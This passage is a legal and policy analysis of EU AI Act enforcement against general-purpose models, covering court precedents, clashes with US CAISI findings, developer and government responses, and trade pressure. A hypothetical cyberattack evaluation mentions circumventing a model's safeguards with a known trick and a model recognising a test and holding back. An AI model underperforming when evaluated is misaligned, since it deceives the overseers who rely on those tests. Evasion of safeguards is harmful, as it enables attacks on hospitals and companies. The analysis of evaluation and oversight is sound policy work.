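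Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, according to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case. It challenged the ban and lost in the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the judges rejected all of Pfizer's arguments, including those about the risk assessment and the reasons for the ban.

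The judges held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council. But an institution that departs from such an opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. The judges found that the Council met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other international and national bodies, but they did not decide which scientists were right.

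The scientific panel is the AI Act's closest equivalent to that committee. If the panel advised that a model was safe and the Commission restricted it anyway, a court could apply *Pfizer* almost directly. CAISI does not advise the EU, so the Commission's duty to answer CAISI's report follows less clearly from *Pfizer*.

*Artegodan*, a judgment from the same year reproduced on the legal database BAILII, helps to fill this gap. Several companies had challenged the Commission's decision to withdraw their slimming drugs from the market. The General Court said that the EU's medicines committee had to explain any significant disagreement with expert reports the companies submitted, especially where the science was uncertain. It annulled the withdrawal, partly because the committee had changed its view of the drugs without new evidence. The Court of Justice later upheld the result, but only because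 the Commission had lacked the power to act.

The EU courts can annul a Commission decision over a single technical mistake. In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens. The EU's experts had relied on a study in which rats inhaled the powder, but they had used an unsuitable particle density to calculate how much of the rats' lungs the powder filled. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. In an AI case, a faulty test environment or a miscount of successful attacks could also lead to annulment if the conclusion depended on it.

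### How far precaution helps the Commission

The precautionary principle allows EU institutions to act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. In *Pfizer*, the Council did not have to wait for conclusive proof that antibiotic resistance passed from animals to people. It banned the drug six months before an EU working group was due to report on resistance in mid-1999. The same day, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on another antibiotic in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), although the committee on animal nutrition had not given a specific opinion on the risk from that drug.

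Under *Pfizer*, an EU institution may not take precautionary measures based on a purely hypothetical risk or conjecture, and it must first assess the available evidence as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. In 2018 the General Court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not properly assessed the consequences of imposing them or of not imposing them. The Commission would therefore be wise, before withdrawing a model, to consider the effect on the hospitals and companies that rely on it to defend themselves.

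These cases come mostly from health, food and the environment, but *Artegodan* described precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers safety. The Code of Practice recognises the importance of precaution for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed. The principle should therefore be relevant to a model that could shut down hospitals, although the courts have not yet decided this. Article 93 sets a similar standard. It requires a "serious and substantiated concern", which is more than a suspicion but less than proof that harm will occur.

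The principle helps the Commission much less when it wants to impose a fine. The Commission then has to prove that the provider breached a duty or refused to cooperate, and uncertainty about what the model might do does not prove either.

### A disagreement over cyberattacks

Suppose an American company releases a closed model in Europe. CAISI finds no serious increase in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Commission evaluates the same model, finds serious and substantiated concern, and asks the company to restrict it. The company files CAISI's report and then sues. Both evaluators used the same simulated company network:

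| | CAISI | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Close to the public release | Internal version that does not refuse |
| Token limit per run | 10 million | 100 million |
| Completed attacks | 0 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Comparison | Models already on sale | Possible harm in the EU |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the model's true success rate were 20 percent in both tests, CAISI would still have about an 11 percent chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts. The Commission could reasonably give more weight to its larger test. That would be much harder to justify if CAISI had made 100 attempts under the same conditions, because a model with a 20 percent success rate would almost never fail all of them.

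The Commission can probably defend its higher token limit by showing that criminals could afford it. UK AISI estimated that a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. If the company's model cost the same and succeeded in one run out of five, a completed attack would cost $425 on average. A court would be more sceptical if the model succeeded only after the Commission's experts had worked on it for a month with tools that no attacker had.

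The outcome of the case could depend on which version of the model the Commission tested. It tested one without refusals, which European customers cannot buy. It would therefore have to explain how an attacker might get the same help, for example by stealing the model or tricking the public version. If it repeated the tests on the public version with a known trick and saw six completed attacks in 40 attempts, its case would be strong. If the safeguards stopped every attempt and the Commission had no evidence that anyone could get around them, the court would probably annul the restriction. The choice of version would matter much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

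CAISI's comparison with other models would not invalidate the EU finding, since capabilities count as high-impact even if they only match those of the most advanced models. But the comparison would help the company argue that the restriction was disproportionate, because attackers could switch to one of three equally capable models if those stayed on sale. The Commission would need to explain why it had acted against this model first, or choose a milder measure, such as better monitoring of suspicious customers.

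The company could also object that the simulated network was too easy. UK AISI and CAISI warned in their Kimi K3 study that their network had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The Commission could conclude from a similar test that small, poorly protected organisations were in danger. It would need other evidence to claim that the model could shut down a well-defended power grid. Without that evidence, the court could annul the decision because the conclusion went further than the test.

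The Commission might argue that CAISI's result was too low because the model had recognised the test and held back. It could support this with passages from the model's reasoning, or with a second test in which the model did better once the simulation looked more realistic. Without such evidence, the argument would be the kind of conjecture that *Pfizer* rules out, since the Commission could use it to dismiss any reassuring result.

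## What developers and governments do when findings conflict

A court case over conflicting findings could take years, and in the meantime the developer has to decide what to sell and where. A Commission decision applies only to the EU market, so it cannot take a model off sale in the United States or China. A favourable American finding does not lift a European restriction, so the developer must follow the stricter finding wherever it applies.

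| Who is concerned | What the Commission can do | What the home government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Commission | Require changes or restrict the model in the EU | Leave the model on sale at home, object, threaten tariffs, or support the developer in court |
| Only the home institute | Nothing, unless it finds a breach or a risk of its own | Restrict the model at home and, through export controls, abroad |
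| Both, but they want different measures | Enforce its measures in the EU | Enforce its own measures at home and on exports |

Different measures are often compatible. If the Commission asked an American company to check the identity of European customers who use its model for security work, and the US government asked it to block a known way around the safeguards, the company could do both. It would be unable to comply with both governments only if one prohibited what the other required, as the June export order could have done.

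The US government can block Europeans' access to a model that the Commission considers safe, but the Commission cannot block Americans' access. An EU restriction also protects Europeans only partly, because a criminal in Brazil could use the unrestricted version to attack a hospital in Belgium.

When only the home institute has concerns about a model, developers have little guidance on what will follow. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the United States has no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. He says the government could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do with other models, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The second approach would cover far more models and is easier to administer, since officials would not need to know what every competing model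 can do.

### What a developer can do

If the Commission objects to a model, its developer can change the model everywhere, sell a separate EU version, withhold the model from the EU, or comply while challenging the Commission in court. Companies have tried all four under other EU laws.

Companies have reason to change a product worldwide when making two versions would cost more than making one. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put USB-C on new iPhones everywhere in 2023, more than a year before the deadline. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The same could happen with AI models if the Commission asked for a change that required expensive retraining, since few companies would want to maintain two differently trained models.

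A separate EU version is more practical when the change is in the software around the model. An American company could apply a stricter filter to European accounts without changing the model. Apple did something similar in 2024, when it allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU but not in the United States. A Chinese developer might need separate versions anyway, because China's rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Commission might object to some of the resulting answers.

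OpenAI combined the two approaches in 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country at the end of March. It then let users everywhere turn off their chat history and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks.

Companies have also withheld products from the EU, usually for a limited time. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their US release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

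Meta's case lasted longer. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". The dispute was mainly about data protection, since Ireland's regulator had just asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, but the licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that could process images. Llama 4 had the same exclusion in April 2025, a month before Meta began training on Europeans' posts.

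The licence still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on Meta's models. A start-up in Texas could sell a Llama-based assistant in Spain, but a Spanish start-up could not build one. Under the Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, a developer avoids responsibility for such products only if it clearly excludes the EU. A licence that expressly allows European customers to use them might not be clear enough.

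Leaving the EU to avoid a fine would rarely make financial sense. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, leaving would cost it €4 billion in sales a year. Withholding only the model that could lead to a fine would cost much less, particularly if European customers will accept an older one.

Complying while suing is probably the best choice for a large company that thinks the Commission is wrong, because it keeps its customers while it waits for a judgment. But a company may decide that a feature is not worth defending in court. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a programme in TikTok Lite that rewarded users for watching videos. ByteDance suspended it in the EU two days later and that August made a binding commitment not to bring it back. An AI company might similarly withdraw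 one risky tool, such as an agent that tests networks for weaknesses, and keep the rest of its model on sale.

### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek's experience in Italy was different because the company initially denied that European law applied to it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where it was stored. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

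The order concerned personal data, not the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, and Italians could still download them or use R1 through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, which added it the week of the order. An Italian business that ran R1 on its own servers sent no data to China, so R1's continued availability was arguably good for privacy, though it would have been a bad outcome if the authority had been worried about what the model could do.

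In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. That month, Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek, which had earlier disputed Italian jurisdiction, made legal commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian. The commitments cover only DeepSeek's own service, so they don't help people who run the model's weights elsewhere.

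### Why withdrawal works poorly against open weights

An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded, and they could upload those under another name. People also shrink popular models so that they run on cheaper machines. DeepSeek itself published smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of these models can run on a laptop.

The large models are harder to run, but a determined criminal could still run them. GLM-5 needs at least ten H100 chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, ten cost $30 an hour, and the criminal can rent them outside the EU.

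Withdrawal would still have some effect. The developer would have to close its own European service, and cloud companies and banks would probably stop using the model, even though the order was not addressed to them. But the users who stopped would mostly be those the Commission has least reason to worry about. A hospital's security team might stop using the model to find flaws in its own software while attackers kept using it. The team might also miss later versions with better safeguards.

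The Commission therefore has the most influence before a developer publishes the weights. It could ask the developer to test the model more thoroughly, remove a dangerous ability, or first offer the model as a closed service that the developer can switch off. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission may get no warning of a model below the compute threshold. Once the weights are public, it may be more useful to warn hospitals and companies about the attacks the model makes easier and help them fix their systems.

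### American objections and trade threats

The US government has objected to European technology rules throughout Trump's second term. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission published the Code in July.

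The trade threats have mostly concerned other laws. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion under competition law, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 lets the United States impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

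In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened European companies with fees or restrictions in the United States, naming Mistral as a possible target, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would continue to enforce its rules fairly. The threat to Mistral shows how Washington could respond to an AI Act restriction on an American model by restricting a European competitor.

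The two sides were also talking by April 2026, when Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes him and sets out how the United States could investigate the DMA if the talks failed. Greer told a congressional committee the same month that he hoped to see "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital rules, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

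The dispute escalated in July. Members of Congress urged Trump to investigate the DMA and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Greer responded in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A Google spokesperson thanked the administration for its engagement.

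By early December there was no public sign that the United States had formally opened that investigation. It did propose a 15 percent tariff on EU goods on 25 November, but this followed a separate eight-month investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that also covered at least a dozen other trading partners, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). None of these threats was a response to a Commission decision about a general-purpose AI model, because the Commission had not made one. But Trump objected to the Google fine as an attack on American companies, and he could object to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic in the same terms.

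### CAISI's role in resisting foreign rules

The American institute CAISI could become involved in such a dispute because its mandate includes resisting foreign rules that Washington considers excessive. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) announced in June 2025 that the department would make the institute "pro-innovation". NIST also tasks it with helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

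CAISI cannot block a Commission decision. It could publish a more favourable test result, criticise the Commission's methods, or argue for different standards in international meetings. Any of these could be legitimate and even useful, since the Commission might be wrong. But CAISI's mandate gives it a reason to look harder for mistakes in a finding against an American model than in one against a Chinese model. Its tasks include looking for backdoors and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

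The center might also have nothing to publish. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why it had stopped releasing its reports, according to ABC News. Critics of its closer ties to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while supporters think the ties could bring it more influence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. A developer in a dispute with the Commission would benefit if an institute in its own country produced results that outsiders could check.

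### How China might respond

China does not appear to have campaigned against the AI Act as the United States has against EU digital rules. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government said that companies should strictly follow other countries' laws when they supply AI products there. Under that principle, DeepSeek should answer the Commission's questions.

Beijing was less accommodating when several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. The foreign ministry said China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology, and denied that the government made companies collect or store data illegally. The Commission would therefore be more likely to avoid a dispute if it tested American and Chinese models the same way and published its reasons for treating one more strictly.

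China has retaliated against European measures it considered unfair. In June 2025 the EU shut Chinese companies out of most large public contracts for medical devices, and about two weeks later China imposed a similar restriction on European companies. China also put duties on European brandy after the EU raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Few European AI companies depend on Chinese customers, so if Beijing retaliated over an AI model, it would probably target another industry.

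China's export measures of October 2026 were not clearly a response to the EU. The commerce ministry announced that exporters would have to register 40 more products, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The list covered biotechnology and solar power as well as AI, and a response to the AI Act would probably not have needed to include solar power.

### Whether Brussels would hesitate

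The Commission has good reason to be cautious with American developers, because the United States could respond to a fine with tariffs. EU companies exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed at that level, each extra percentage point of tariff on these goods would cost over €5 billion a year, although American buyers would pay part of that. A €600 million fine on an AI company is much smaller, and most of the lost sales would hit carmakers and other exporters with no connection to AI.

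Some evidence suggests that trade already affects the Commission's timing. In September 2025 it reportedly held back its fine on Google because its trade commissioner was worried about the tariff talks. The Commission has also been willing to make concessions on trade itself. In July, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) described it as ready to accept new US tariffs. On 1 December the EU-US trade deal was under pressure again because of 50 percent steel tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

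The US government can also pressure individuals. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States.

Europe's dependence on American models is another reason for the Commission to hesitate before restricting them. When the June export order cut off Anthropic's newest models, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", as Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A Commission restriction would similarly limit Europeans' access, but by the Commission's own choice. It would be easier to defend if Europeans could switch to an equally good model. The Commission has proposed measures to strengthen Europe's AI, cloud and chip industries, but these will take years.

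The threats have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. It delayed its September 2025 fine against Google by only days. It announced the next one in July 2026, on the same day the White House announced new tariffs on more than 60 countries. It also fined X €120 million, despite strong American objections to its platform rules.

The EU's market of about 450 million people is too valuable for most large companies to abandon, judging by the choices of Apple, Google and ByteDance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, and both have given ENISA access to advanced models. Some of this cooperation may be public relations, but the companies would have less reason to cooperate if the market were small.

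Trump also now needs more time to carry out his tariff threats. Superville and Binkley note that the Supreme Court struck down his biggest tariffs, and he now relies on Section 301, which requires an investigation first. The investigation into manufacturing capacity took eight months. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. A Democratic Congress could make it politically harder to punish the EU for regulating AI, although the president already has the legal power to impose these tariffs.

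The evidence suggests that the Commission would act but hesitate over when and how severely. It would probably find a fine or a required safeguard easier to impose than a ban on a model that millions of Europeans use. Acting against a Chinese open-weight model might be politically easier, but the Commission would have less leverage, because a developer that earns nothing in the EU has little to lose there.

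### Attempts to align testing

Governments would have fewer of these disputes if they tested models together. On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for international cooperation on testing and evaluating frontier models, and was expected to invite Canada and the United Kingdom to take part, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also planned to discuss with the leading laboratories how to support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier". Her call was not binding. Canada and the United Kingdom would be useful partners, but the EU's most likely disputes are with the United States and China.

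Finland and Norway also have an initiative on international testing. It could not bind the Commission, which alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, much less the US or Chinese government.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that the organisations behind the autumn open letter to EU leaders asked those leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board agrees common standards for banks and other financial firms and checks whether its members have adopted them, but the standards have no legal force in a country until it puts them into its own law. If the new board worked the same way, it could give the AI Office and CAISI a common test for cyberattacks, but each government would still decide how to respond to the results.

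Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This proposal has the most suitable membership because the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. But G20 declarations are political promises, and all members have to agree on the wording. Britain also has no comprehensive AI law of its own to point to, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

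The Commission is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again. According to Uuk, von der Leyen sees a chance to work with the new Congress but expects it to take time.

None of the four proposals would bind a government or a developer as it stands. A treaty could, and the EU and the United States already have one for inspecting medicine factories. Under this mutual recognition agreement, whose current rules on medicines took effect in 2017, European regulators can rely on American inspections of factories in the United States, and vice versa. Each side first spent years checking that the other's inspectors were good enough. Each can still carry out its own inspections and decide for itself which medicines to allow. A similar agreement on AI could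 let the Commission use CAISI's test results without repeating every test, but the Commission could still restrict a model that the US government would leave on sale.
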